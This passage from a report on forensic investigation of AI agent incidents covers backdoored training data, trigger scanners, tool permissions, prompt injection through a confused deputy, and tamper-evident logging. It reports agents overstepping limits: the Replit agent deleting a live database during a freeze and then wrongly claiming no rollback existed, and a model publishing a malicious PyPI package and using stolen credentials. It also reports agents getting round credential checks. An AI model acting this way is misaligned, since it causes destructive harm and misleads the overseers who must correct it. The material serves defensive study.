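With the paper's values of 50 for a and 1,500 for c, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 76%. These values were chosen for illustration, so the close match with the experiment does not independently support the explanation.

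Investigators who screen the 5,000 suspect lists on their own will wrongly conclude that they are harmless. Retraining after removing either the suspect lists or the clean lists stops the backdoor's German answers, so a retraining experiment can't by itself identify the attacker, and investigators may blame whoever supplied the clean lists.

The investigator should therefore remove only the suspect data from the original mixture, then check which group contains the trigger. In nine versions of the experiment, removing the names from all the examples eliminated the German answers.

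Gemma learned the backdoor without any clean data once there were about 50,000 poisoned lists. Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments tested only two small language models, both fine-tuned, so it is unclear how common the effect is in larger models or in training from scratch.

### Searching for hidden triggers

An investigator who finds a backdoor's trigger can search for it in the training data and logs. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool that looks for triggers without knowing what the backdoor does. The tool first gets the model to reproduce text it memorised in training, because poisoned models tend to leak their poisoned examples. It then picks out suspicious phrases and scores them.

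The scanner gives a phrase a high score if the model's attention focuses on it in isolation and the model's answers become much less random. It also uses the fact that a partial or slightly altered trigger often still works. It outputs a ranked list of candidate phrases, which the investigator must test by adding each one to ordinary prompts and counting the harmful answers.

The scanner needs the model's files and works best when a backdoor produces the same output every time. It may also be less effective against a Lazarus edit, which may leave no poisoned training text to extract.

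Some triggers aren't phrases. Lazarus can respond to a change of date, and MetaBackdoor responds to the length of the input, so a long but ordinary conversation can activate it. In one demonstration of MetaBackdoor, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75% of trials once the conversation passed 700 tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes). Help Net Security reports that the researchers tried three representative defences, all of which failed or caught the attack only by accident.

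Shortening a conversation to isolate the harmful request, or replaying it a week later, might remove the trigger, so the first replay should use the full original input, including any date the model saw.

A broader audit can succeed without a known trigger. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 Anthropic study, four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden objective. Three teams found it by methods that included analysing the training data, probing the model's behaviour and studying its internal features. The teams knew to look for concerning behaviour, whereas an operator who sees a few strange refunds might not.

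### Testing whether one model derives from another

If a public base model turns out to be poisoned, every operator needs to know which of their models are derived from it, because the MetaBackdoor results suggest that fine-tuned versions can inherit the problem. A model's name and documentation may be wrong or missing, especially if it has passed through several developers.

To check whether one model was fine-tuned from another, an investigator who has both sets of weights can compare corresponding layers. Fine-tuning usually leaves a model much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. Without the weights, the investigator can ask both models the same questions and check whether their answers agree more often than those of unrelated models. This comparison matters because two models may also agree because they learned from similar text.

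A positive result establishes that two models are related, but it may not show which one, if either, is the parent, since two models that share a parent can also resemble each other. It also does not show that the harmful behaviour came from the parent, so an investigator still has to test the parent for the same behaviour.

Descent can also affect which training data is suspect. Traits can pass from one model to another through data that seems unrelated to them, as in the German experiment. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work which found that this transfer requires both models to start from the same base. If the shop's model shares a base with a compromised model, any training data that the compromised model wrote is worth checking, even if it seems harmless.

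### What lineage records add to a ranked list

Influence estimates and trigger searches give an investigator a ranked list of suspect training examples. Lineage records, which trace each example from its source into a training run, can show what the suspect examples have in common.

Suppose the shop ranks its 200,000 training conversations by their influence on the bad refunds and examines the top 500. The conversations look normal, but the lineage records show that 430 of them came from a batch that one contractor delivered in March. That batch makes up only 2% of the dataset, so about ten of the top 500 would come from it if the ranking were unrelated to source.

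The contractor's batch may have more influence on refunds simply because the contractor handled most of the shop's refund conversations. The shop should compare the batch with other refund conversations, then retrain without it while keeping the rest of the mixture unchanged. This retraining experiment is practical because lineage has narrowed the search from 200,000 examples to one batch.

The records can also rule out suspected examples. FG-Trac records whether each example was used for training, validation or testing. An example used only for testing never changed the weights, so the model could not have learned from it, however high its score. FG-Trac also links examples to training events and model versions, so an investigator can check whether the model was trained on a suspected example before the first bad checkpoint.

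Chen and colleagues protect these records with a Merkle tree, so an investigator can detect any later change to an influence score. The score is still an estimate, however, and the Merkle tree does not make it more accurate.

Given Clarke and colleagues' results, a useful lineage record has to cover both clean and suspicious data, and the proportions of each. A new batch of clean examples could activate poison that had no effect in the previous version. If the shop recorded only the batches that failed screening, it could not rebuild the mixture that caused the problem.

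Lineage records usually stop at the base model, because few public models declare their training data. The shop's records of its own dataset also can't show whether the contractor planted the conversations or received them from someone else. But the shop can search its attestations for the March batch and test every other model trained on it.

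## How do tool permissions turn an error or an attack into damage?

Even if the contractor's conversations taught the shop's model to approve bad refunds, they changed only the text the model produces. A customer receives money when other software turns that text into a payment. The same software would pay out after a mistake by the model or a prompt injection, so the damage depends heavily on what the software permits.

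### One refund, from text to payment

Suppose a customer asks the assistant to refund order 4471, which is 90 days old. The refund passes through five steps:

1. **Definition.** The program that runs the agent gives the model a description of the refund tool, including its name, its purpose and the details it needs (an order number and an amount).
2. **Request.** The model writes a short piece of structured text that names the tool and fills in "4471" and "$80". Nothing has happened outside the program yet.
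3. **Policy check.** The program compares the request with its rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person. Some programs have no such step.
4. **Credential.** The tool's code attaches the shop's payment credential and sends the request to the payment system.
5. **Acceptance.** The payment system checks the credential and any limits the shop has set on it, then pays.

The 30-day rule in the shop's system prompt can affect only the request, because no later step uses the prompt. To enforce the rule, the shop has to put it in the policy check or the payment system.

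*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions, applies Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that software should check authority at the moment someone uses it. For example, even if someone approved the refund tool on Monday, the software should check authority again before refunding order 4471 on Saturday.

Written rules do not reliably stop agents from causing harm. Wang and colleagues repeated the relevant rule in the user's message in replications where agents usually caused harm, and the agents still did so in 67% to 80% of runs. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had more success in simulated security exercises when they added a line saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. In the most troublesome scenarios, attacks on outside targets fell from 26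 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement, but a failure rate of about one in twelve would be unacceptable for a payment limit.

### More authority than the tool list suggests

Suppose the shop has a second agent, which helps engineers with fault reports. One of its tools can read support tickets but not change them. The other is a shell, which runs commands on the server so the agent can search log files. The server also runs a deployment script, and someone has stored the script's cloud token in an environment variable, a setting that programs on the server can read.

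To work out the agent's effective permissions, an investigator lists the credentials within its reach and what each one allows. Some of those actions reveal further credentials, so the investigator repeats the exercise until nothing new turns up:

| Credential within reach | How the agent reaches it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system key | Through the ticket tool | Read tickets |
| Server account | Through the shell | Read the server's files and settings, run programs, contact other machines |
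| Cloud token | In the server's settings | Read and delete stored files, read the company's password store |
| Database password | In the password store | Change or delete customer orders |

This agent can delete every order the shop has, even though its tool list makes it look like one that reads tickets and searches logs. It doesn't need a "delete orders" tool because it can use the shell to run a program that deletes them.

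Ordinary products can also give agents more access than a task needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes an agent that connects to GitHub with a common type of access token. One broad permission on the token lets the agent use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access, even if the user only wanted help with one project.

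Agents also use permissions they don't need. The same paper cites a test of 11 language-model agents across 544 scenarios. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases when a weaker one would have been enough.

Permissions can also combine across agents. If one of the shop's agents can read customer records and pass messages to another that can email outsiders, the two together can leak the records, though neither could alone. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes checking for such combinations at the design stage.

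### Why an injected action looks authorised

Anyone who can open a support ticket can write text that the fault-report agent will read. If an attacker's ticket contains a prompt injection and the agent follows it, the agent takes in the instruction through its read-only tool and carries it out with the shell's permissions, so the attacker never needs a password.

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who has none. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies the idea to agents and treats every tool available to the model as authority the model always holds, whether or not the task requires it.

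Suppose the agent uses the cloud token to copy a customer file. The cloud provider's log might record the following:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | Saturday 03:12 |
| Identity | deployment-script |
| Action | Read customers.csv |
| Result | Allowed |

Every field in the entry is accurate. The token was genuine and had permission to read the file, and the request came from the shop's own server. The agent does not appear in the entry because the token belongs to the deployment script, so an investigator might begin by questioning the engineer who maintains that script.

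The log would look the same if the agent had misread a harmless ticket, or if an intruder on the server had used the token without the agent. To tell these apart, the investigator needs the agent's own tool log and the text the agent read shortly before 03:12. If the tool log is complete and shows no command at that time, an intruder becomes more likely.

### The Replit database deletion

Jason Lemkin, who founded the software-business community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an app with Replit's agent, which writes and runs software from plain-language requests. The Stack reports that the agent was using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 models. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. On July 18 he posted that the agent had deleted the app's entire database. According to SaaStr, the database held records of 1,206 executives and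 more than 1,196 companies.

The freeze existed only as instructions to the agent. SaaStr says these included eleven warnings in capital letters, but that Replit's design made a real freeze impossible to enforce. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings alongside a different fault, in which the agent created a database of 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear how many concerned the freeze. On July 20 Lemkin wrote that nobody could enforce a freeze in such apps, and that the agent broke his again seconds later.

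The agent could delete the live data because Replit's apps used a single database for both development and real customers. Lemkin had assumed that each had its own database. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this "should never be possible".

Why the agent issued the command is less certain. The agent wrote that it had panicked after database queries returned nothing, but it gave this explanation afterwards, and the explanation may not describe what produced the command. The Stack notes that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check the explanation against what the agent had seen.

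The agent also falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the data and that Replit's rollback function did not cover databases. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked. According to The Stack, Replit had already publicly documented that a rollback reversed database changes.

SaaStr calls the false claim deception, but it also says that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. A model without that information could easily have made up the claim. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future. An investigator should also challenge it and ask the company that runs the backups what it can restore.

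Replit began separating development and production databases within days. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says the change was then in beta. Masad also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the production database and reads live data through a read-only copy. The agent's work can still affect live data when a user publishes an app, because Replit then applies structural changes from the development database to the production one, after warning about possible data loss and asking for approval. An app may also use an outside database through a connection the user added, and Replit's separation of development and production may not protect that database.

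Old credentials delayed the full separation of databases for some users. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an app also copied its database address, so the original and the copy used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases in June 2026, almost a year after Lemkin's loss.

### The agent that published a package

Replit's agent had a credential it should not have had, while the Anthropic model that published a malicious package on PyPI obtained one that nobody had given it.

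Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's systems and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt said that the model had no internet access and set no limits on where it could search. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open, and neither Anthropic nor its partner Irregular, which supplied the environment, had noticed.

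The fictional company's setup instructions referred to a nonexistent package, and the model reasoned that the company's machines would install whatever it published under that name. To publish on PyPI, the model needed an account, which required an email address, and the email services it tried required a phone number.

The model tried and failed to pay for a phone number, including with credentials for online payment processors. It then found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked, registered an account and published three versions of the package. One of the 15 systems that ran it was a security company's scanner, which routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The model used the scanner's credentials to enter the company's database.

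PyPI's security systems removed the package. Anthropic discovered the incident in July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face intrusion prompted it to review 141,006 evaluation runs. The incidents it found affected three organisations, and the first two that Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

A list of the agent's credentials before the run would not have included a PyPI account. An agent with internet access can register for services, so its permissions include whatever those services offer to anyone who signs up. Blocking internet access would have prevented this attack, but narrowing the credentials Anthropic had issued would not. The security company's weakness was that its scanner ran untrusted code where that code could read working credentials. LiteLLM's build pipeline had similarly exposed its publishing credentials to Trivy.

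In July, Anthropic said that the model had believed it was in a simulation, and called the incidents closer to operational failures than to model failures. In a later assessment, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's stated beliefs. Researchers reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

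The assessment attributes the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness, and Anthropic found no single cause in the model's training. When Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the attack, new monitors that block actions as they happen caught it reliably. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed it because it relied on that reasoning and classified the environment as simulated. For the same reason, investigators should give more weight to an agent's actions than to its explanation of them.

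### Narrower credentials and separate systems

A narrower credential limits what an agent can do however it came to attempt it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to reduce authority, which the shop could apply as follows:

- **Tools:** show the support assistant only the tools that its job requires.
- **Calls:** allow a refund only when the current conversation concerns one.
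- **Arguments:** accept only orders that belong to this customer, are less than 30 days old and cost no more than the customer paid.
- **Data:** return the order's status to the model without the customer's card details or address.
- **Delegation:** if the assistant hands work to another agent, give that agent only the access its part of the work requires.

Narrower credentials were among the tool checks that worked well in tests by Wang and colleagues, but the published totals do not show how much the credentials contributed on their own.

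Agents got around some of these checks by reaching the same result another way. One check blocked agents from filling in a saved password on a website the user had not named. When the site offered a button that reused an existing login, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna pressed it in one of three runs. A credential with no access to the site would have blocked both routes.

Separating test and production systems protects live data from mistakes made during testing. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the Replit incident with software tests that recreated a database table. Agents wiped the customer records in about half of the runs when the tests used the live database, but the records survived in all 15 runs when the tests used a temporary one.

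Separation requires the operator to maintain two systems and keep their structures aligned. It also won't help with the shop's support assistant, which has to issue real refunds.

### Confirmation by a person

Asking a person for confirmation can prevent an action that the agent has permission to take but shouldn't, such as deleting a database during a freeze. This works only if the person reads the request and understands what will happen.

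*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

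Better approval screens might help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares four designs. The fullest links a proposed action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequence. This could matter for the shop, where a $40 refund looks harmless unless the screen also shows the 200 refunds before it. *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) suggests telling users whether they could undo an action, and warning them more strongly if they couldn't.

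### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow tracking labels each piece of information with its source and keeps the label attached as the agent works. Suppose a customer attaches a document containing instructions to send a refund to a different bank account. The software labels the account number as coming from a customer's file. When the agent requests the refund, the software checks the label and blocks the request, because its rules allow account numbers only from the payment record.

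The check doesn't need to recognise the injected text as an attack, so rewording the text doesn't help the attacker. But the check can't prevent damage when all the information comes from a trusted source. If the shop's own configuration file contains the address of the live database, an agent can delete the database using only trusted data.

The operator also has to decide which sources may supply which details, and overly strict rules will block legitimate work. Wang and colleagues recorded how often GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task under each kind of defence:

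| Defence | Tasks completed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 of 234 | 40% |
| Tool checks | 57 of 120 | 48% |
| Data-flow tracking | 18 of 27 | 67% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 7 of 27 | 26% |

Each row covers a different mix of tasks, so the table does not show that data-flow tracking makes agents more capable. The figure for confirmation is probably low because the agent stopped to wait for an answer or the simulated user declined a necessary step. The other four models completed between 63% and 81% of their tasks with confirmation, more than they did without any defence. These figures don't include the time a real employee would spend reading requests.

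### The permission records an investigator needs

To establish what the assistant was allowed to do when it issued a refund, the shop's investigators need four kinds of record:

| Record | What it should contain | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The exact rules and tool definitions in force, with their digests and start and end times | Whether the 30-day limit applied at 14:02 on Saturday |
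| Grants | Each permission given to an agent, account or credential, with who gave it, when, and when it ended | Whether someone widened the assistant's access on Friday |
| Identity | The agent, the session, the user it was serving and the credential it used for each call | Whether the assistant or a thief issued the refund |
| Approvals | The exact request, what the screen showed, who or what answered, and how long the approval lasted | Whether a person agreed to this refund |

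The settings that investigators find on Monday may differ from Saturday's, so they need both the current version and the history from every system that made a decision. The shop's policy may have required a manager's approval for large refunds while the payment company accepted any amount from the same credential. In that case, a thief with the credential could have bypassed the manager.

Shared credentials make the identity record much less useful. If the support assistant, the accounts team and a nightly script all use one payment key, the payment company's log will show the same name for all three. With separate keys, the shop could see which of them issued a refund, and could revoke one key without stopping the others. An agent that acts for many customers should also pass on a session number, because its own name will not show whose conversation led to the payment.

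An approval entry may not mean that a person agreed. In the simulated exercises by Souly and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission and received only an automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, it treated the message as permission in 44% of runs. The record should therefore include the exact wording of each reply and who or what sent it.

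Even a person's approval may show little about what they intended. *Let the Agent Do It* warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. If an employee approved 60 refunds in two minutes, the log proves they clicked, but they probably did not check each order. Some coding agents also let a user approve either one action or a whole session, so an investigator has to find out which the user chose before treating a later action as approved.

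Logged refusals are useful evidence too, because an agent may look for another way to do what a user or a policy has just blocked. If the policy refused an $80 refund at 14:02 and the assistant issued two $40 refunds on the same order at 14:03, the two approved entries would look normal in a log that left out the refusal.

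## Which records must exist before an incident, and when can they be trusted?

On Monday the shop can copy its existing logs, but they will include the refund that the policy blocked at 14:02 on Saturday only if a program recorded the refusal at the time. The shop therefore has to decide before an incident what each log entry contains, which program writes it and how long to keep it.

### One log entry, field by field

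Suppose the assistant refunds order 4471 and a logging service records the call. The values below are fictional, and b85d31ce is the model folder with the altered chat template.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Saturday 14:02:09 UTC, from the logging service's clock | What happened just before and just after? |
| Request identifier | req-7731, in session s-208 | Whose conversation led to this call, and which payment matches it? |
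| Model digest | b85d31ce, on server A | Which model files produced the request? |
| Prompt version | Digest 3e9046aa | What had the shop told the assistant to do? |
| Policy version and decision | Refund policy 12, allowed | Which limits applied, and did the check pass? |
| Retrieved documents | Returns policy, digest c41f7702; customer attachment, digest 77b0e915 | What had the model read? |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, order 4471, $80, original card | What exactly did the assistant request? |
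| Result | Paid, reference P-5520 | Did the request take effect? |
| Credential identity | Support assistant's payment key | Whose authority did the payment system accept? |
| Approval | None required under policy 12 | Did a person agree to this refund? |

A log can easily omit the arguments of an agent's action. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, found that the seven minimum log fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that an agent sent an email but not who received it.

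*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) also separates what the model proposed, what the tool ran and what changed as a result. These can differ if, for example, the model requests an $80 refund, a faulty tool sends $800 and the payment system rejects it. An entry containing only "refund, $80" would hide the fault in the tool.

Separate fields also make a long log easier to search. In a simulated incident, Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the safety check that had evaluated a destructive command. A text search returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant, while a search of the correct field returned just that entry.

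For agents that work from a plan, *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests recording how many times the plan has changed since the user approved it. The user may have approved the original plan without seeing the step that did the damage.

Researchers disagree about whether to log the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls on developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between model versions, it can expose private information, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. An operator that can lawfully keep the reasoning probably should, but should treat it as the model's account of events rather than proof of what happened.

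### What a missing field hides

If the shop doesn't record the retrieved text, at least three explanations fit the refund of order 4471 equally well. The customer's attachment may have contained a prompt injection, someone may have altered the returns policy in the document store, or the model may have misjudged an honest request.

A digest would identify the exact version of each document, but nobody can recover the text from it. If the shop keeps only the attachment's digest, it can verify a copy supplied by the customer, but it can't find out what the attachment contained without such a copy.

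Without a record of the policy version, the shop also can't tell whether to repair the software or question an edit to the policy. Suppose version 11 of the refund policy had the 30-day limit, and an engineer published version 12 without it on Friday. If version 11 was still in force on Saturday, the policy check failed. If version 12 was in force, the check worked as written and the engineer's edit let the refund through.

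Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can determine from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Logging more events would therefore not help unless the new entries included that field.

Zhao gives a fictional example in which a firm requires a person to approve certain emails through an authorization server. For one email, the agent's log contains no approval, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. Zhao classes the case as undecidable because the lost log may have contained one. An investigator should report the loss as a record-keeping failure, but should not report that the agent broke the rule.

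In long sessions, many agent programs replace older messages with a summary, which can drop important instructions. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a test in which such programs kept an average of 17% of users' constraints. An investigator who has only the original messages could wrongly conclude that the model ignored a rule that was no longer in its input. The operator should therefore save the input as the model received it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this input among the evidence that systems rarely keep.

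Shah and Kathrotia also measured how much particular fields matter. They ran 240 multi-step agent sessions and planted a fault in half of them, such as an injected instruction, a summary that dropped a rule or an approval that the agent reused after a rollback. They then traced each failure back through the log to the step where it began:

| Log | Faulty sessions traced to the correct step |
|---|---|
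| Full log | 98.3% |
| Without comparisons of text before and after a rewrite | 83.3% |
| Without approvals and identifiers for the model server's saved state | 65.0% |
| Without links from each piece of text to its source | 48.3% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% |

The same researchers designed the log and chose the faults, many of which involve the transfers of text that the log covers, so the percentages would probably differ for real incidents. Even so, half of the failures became untraceable without the links between text and source, which is a good reason to record the retrieved documents.

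### A hash chain with three entries

A log is weak evidence if someone involved in the incident could have edited it afterwards. A hash chain makes later edits detectable by linking each entry to the one before it:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ record_i)

Here record_i is the text of entry i, and H is a method of computing a digest, such as SHA-256. The symbol ‖ means that the two items are joined end to end. The chain begins from a fixed value, h_0. With fictional digests shortened to four characters, and h_0 set to 5a1c, three entries might look like this:

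| Entry | Record | Calculation | Chain value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:01, read customer's attachment | H(5a1c ‖ record 1) | 91e7 |
| 2 | 14:02, refunded $80 on order 4471 | H(91e7 ‖ record 2) | c03b |
| 3 | 14:05, closed conversation | H(c03b ‖ record 3) | 7d42 |

If someone later changes $80 to $30 in record 2, an investigator who recomputes the chain gets 2f98 for that record instead of c03b. The value for record 3 changes too, because it depends on the value for record 2. Deleting record 2 or swapping it with record 1 would also change the final value.

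An intruder who can rewrite the whole file can recompute every chain value, so the new chain will look valid. *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) therefore requires the operator to save chain values regularly outside the program that writes the log, for example in storage that nobody can overwrite. If the shop had saved 7d42 in such storage at 14:05, a rewritten chain would end in a different value, which would reveal the change.

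The newest entries in a log are the least protected. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. A plain hash chain revealed the change at nine positions but missed it at the last entry, because no later entry depended on it. Their full system closed this gap by computing a Merkle root, a single digest that depends on every entry in a batch, for every 100 entries and publishing a value based on it. An intruder could still rewrite entries added since the last published value, which at one entry per second means up to about 100 seconds of entries.

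They publish these values on a public blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 entries. This could help when two companies blame each other and never agreed on a neutral record-keeper. For an internal investigation at the shop, they consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient.

Another defence is to include a secret key in each calculation, so an intruder without the key can't compute valid chain values. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, 100 times each, and detected all 500 attempts. The attackers in these tests did not have the key, but an intruder who found it on the shop's server could forge the log.

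### False entries and missing entries

A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since a program wrote it, but not that the entry was true. If the assistant's program records a refund of $30 when it paid $80, it computes the chain value from the false record, so the chain still verifies. The chain also verifies if the program never records the refund, because the program then links the 14:05 entry directly to the 14:01 entry.

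Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, added a hash chain to the log of aider, a program that runs a coding agent. They then made aider leave the model's reply out of the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence to it in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs.

Logs can also lose entries without tampering. SWE-agent, another widely used agent program, accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model to send just one, but records neither the reply nor the rejection. In the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, SWE-agent left tool calls out of the record in 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or because it rejected a call's arguments, yet the saved records still looked complete.

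Dai and colleagues had one language model audit the source code of 16 agent frameworks and a second model repeat the audit. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the framework itself.

Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for an independent record. In one study, researchers made one change to each of 115 records and asked AI models and human readers to judge whether records had been altered. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the clean ones, which would waste much of an investigator's time. Human readers, deciding by majority in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records.

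### Comparing the log with an independent record

An agent should not be able to change the log that investigators will use to judge it. The shop's fault-report agent has a shell, so it could edit any log file its server account can write to. A separate logging service should run under an account the agent can't use and allow new entries but no changes to old ones.

The service must also record the agent's activity directly. If it only stores what the agent's program sends, it will store any false entries along with the true ones. Dai and colleagues placed their recorder at two points that an agent program can't avoid. One part recorded all traffic between the program and the model, and the other recorded the processes the agent started and the files it changed.

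The method compares an independent record with the program's own log to find events missing from the log and log entries that are probably false because the independent record doesn't contain them. In a test on 84 runs, with the comparison rules fixed beforehand, it detected 64 of 66 alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered logs, although in 15 of them it found calls that SWE-agent had dropped.

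An earlier test on five log formats gave more mixed results. The method detected 109 of 115 alterations, but with the exceptions the researchers had named in advance, it also flagged 37 of 115 clean logs. Most false alarms came from a run's last tool output, which the program never sends back to the model. Operators should expect to spend some time adjusting the rules to their own software.

Recording both model traffic and operating-system events matters because an agent program can give false information to the model as well as to the log. Researchers had a program change the output of failed software tests to show that they had passed. The record of model traffic contained the same false output, but the operating system had recorded that the test process failed, which exposed all 11 false results.

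The tests covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so a support assistant with thousands of conversations might produce problems the researchers did not see. The tests also relied on forcing all network traffic through the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their own system can't record actions that bypass it.

Another company's records can be better still, because the shop's staff and intruders on its servers can't edit them. The shop could compare its tool log with the payment company's list of refunds, matching them by request identifier. Suppose the payment company lists 312 refunds under the assistant's key and the shop's log has 305. The seven extra refunds could come from someone who stole the key, a script that shares it, or calls that the logging service missed. The payment company's record of which machine sent each request could help distinguish these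 causes.

The shop should also look for refunds that appear in its log but not in the payment company's list. The refund may have failed after the tool reported success, or the log entry may be false.

Zhao's example shows why approvals also need an independent record. The agent's chat window recorded a user confirming one email, but the authorization server's complete log contained no approval for it, so the email broke the firm's policy. The confirmation shows that someone using that account clicked a button in software that the agent's operator controls. An approval that a separate system recorded for that recipient and attachment would be stronger evidence.

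Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than proving one. If a shop says that its agent made every refund within the 30-day limit, a single verified refund of a 90-day-old order disproves the claim. To prove it, the shop would need an independent record that would have shown any refund outside the limit. Zhao proves the need for an independent record by comparing two possible histories. In one, the agent made only permitted refunds, and in the other it also made a forbidden refund and didn't log it. The agent's log is the same in both, so it can't show which one happened.

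### What good logs cost

Writing a log entry takes little time compared with calling a language model. The published measurements cover different amounts of work:

| Study | What the system did | Time added | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and Kathrotia | Recorded and checked eight kinds of transfer | 0.01 to 0.08 milliseconds, median | 524 bytes per entry, on average |
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Recorded, chained and batched tool calls | About 0.05 milliseconds, median | 512 bytes per entry |
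| Nian and colleagues | Checked each call before it ran and kept a tamper-evident record | 8.3 milliseconds, median | Not stated |
| Dai and colleagues | Kept an independent record of model traffic, processes and files | Not stated | 2.78 times the size of the agents' own logs |

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, about one call in a hundred took roughly 30 milliseconds because the software had to sign a batch. Most of their tests used simulated workloads. In Dai and colleagues' tests, two of the programs rewrote their whole log at every step, and the recorder kept every copy. They estimate that they could have avoided this duplication and cut their storage to 1.08 times the size of the agents' logs.

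At about 500 bytes per entry, a session with 1,000 entries needs half a megabyte. A company that ran a million such sessions a day would need half a terabyte a day. These figures cover identifiers and digests but not the text of documents and conversations. Shah and Kathrotia estimate that 1,000 full screenshots would take between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes.

For a business the size of the shop, the sensitive data in the logs is probably a bigger problem than storage. Customers type addresses, health details and card numbers into support conversations, and a tool's result can include a password. A complete log collects all of this in one place, where a thief could find it.

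The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the text in an encrypted store with restricted access and putting only its digest in the log. A plain digest does not protect short or predictable values such as phone numbers, because a thief can compute the digest of every possible value and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed digests, which nobody can compute without a secret key.

Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry's text with its own key. An auditor who needs three entries out of 1,000 can receive three keys and read only those entries. The software derives those keys from one key for the whole batch, so an auditor who obtains the batch key can read every entry.

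This design also helps when a customer asks the shop to delete personal data. Removing an entry would break the hash chain, but destroying the entry's key and the batch key makes the text unreadable and leaves the chain intact. Both keys must be destroyed because anyone with the batch key can derive the entry's key again. The operator first has to re-encrypt any other text it wants to keep. Whether this meets the legal requirement for deletion depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining fields reveal about the customer.

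Some systems protect privacy so strictly that they leave an investigator with very little evidence. Logging software may record the time, length and cost of a request but omit its text unless an engineer turns on text logging. With such a log, the shop could show that the assistant read a 2,000-word attachment before the refund, but not whether the attachment contained an instruction.

A model provider may have its own copy of the conversation, which an operator cannot alter. Dai and colleagues retrieved a provider's copies of 708 model calls, and all matched the independent record byte for byte. But a provider may delete its copies after a few weeks, or store none if the customer chose that option. An operator should find out the retention period before an incident and save anything it may need for longer.

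Different parts of the log can have different retention periods. The shop could keep identifiers, versions and digests for two years, keep the full text for six months, and suspend deletion as soon as it suspects an incident. Agents with long-term memory need an exception. Shah and Kathrotia point out that the operator has to keep any conversation that adds to an agent's memory for as long as that memory exists, in order to trace a bad memory to its source.

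### Legal duties in the European Union

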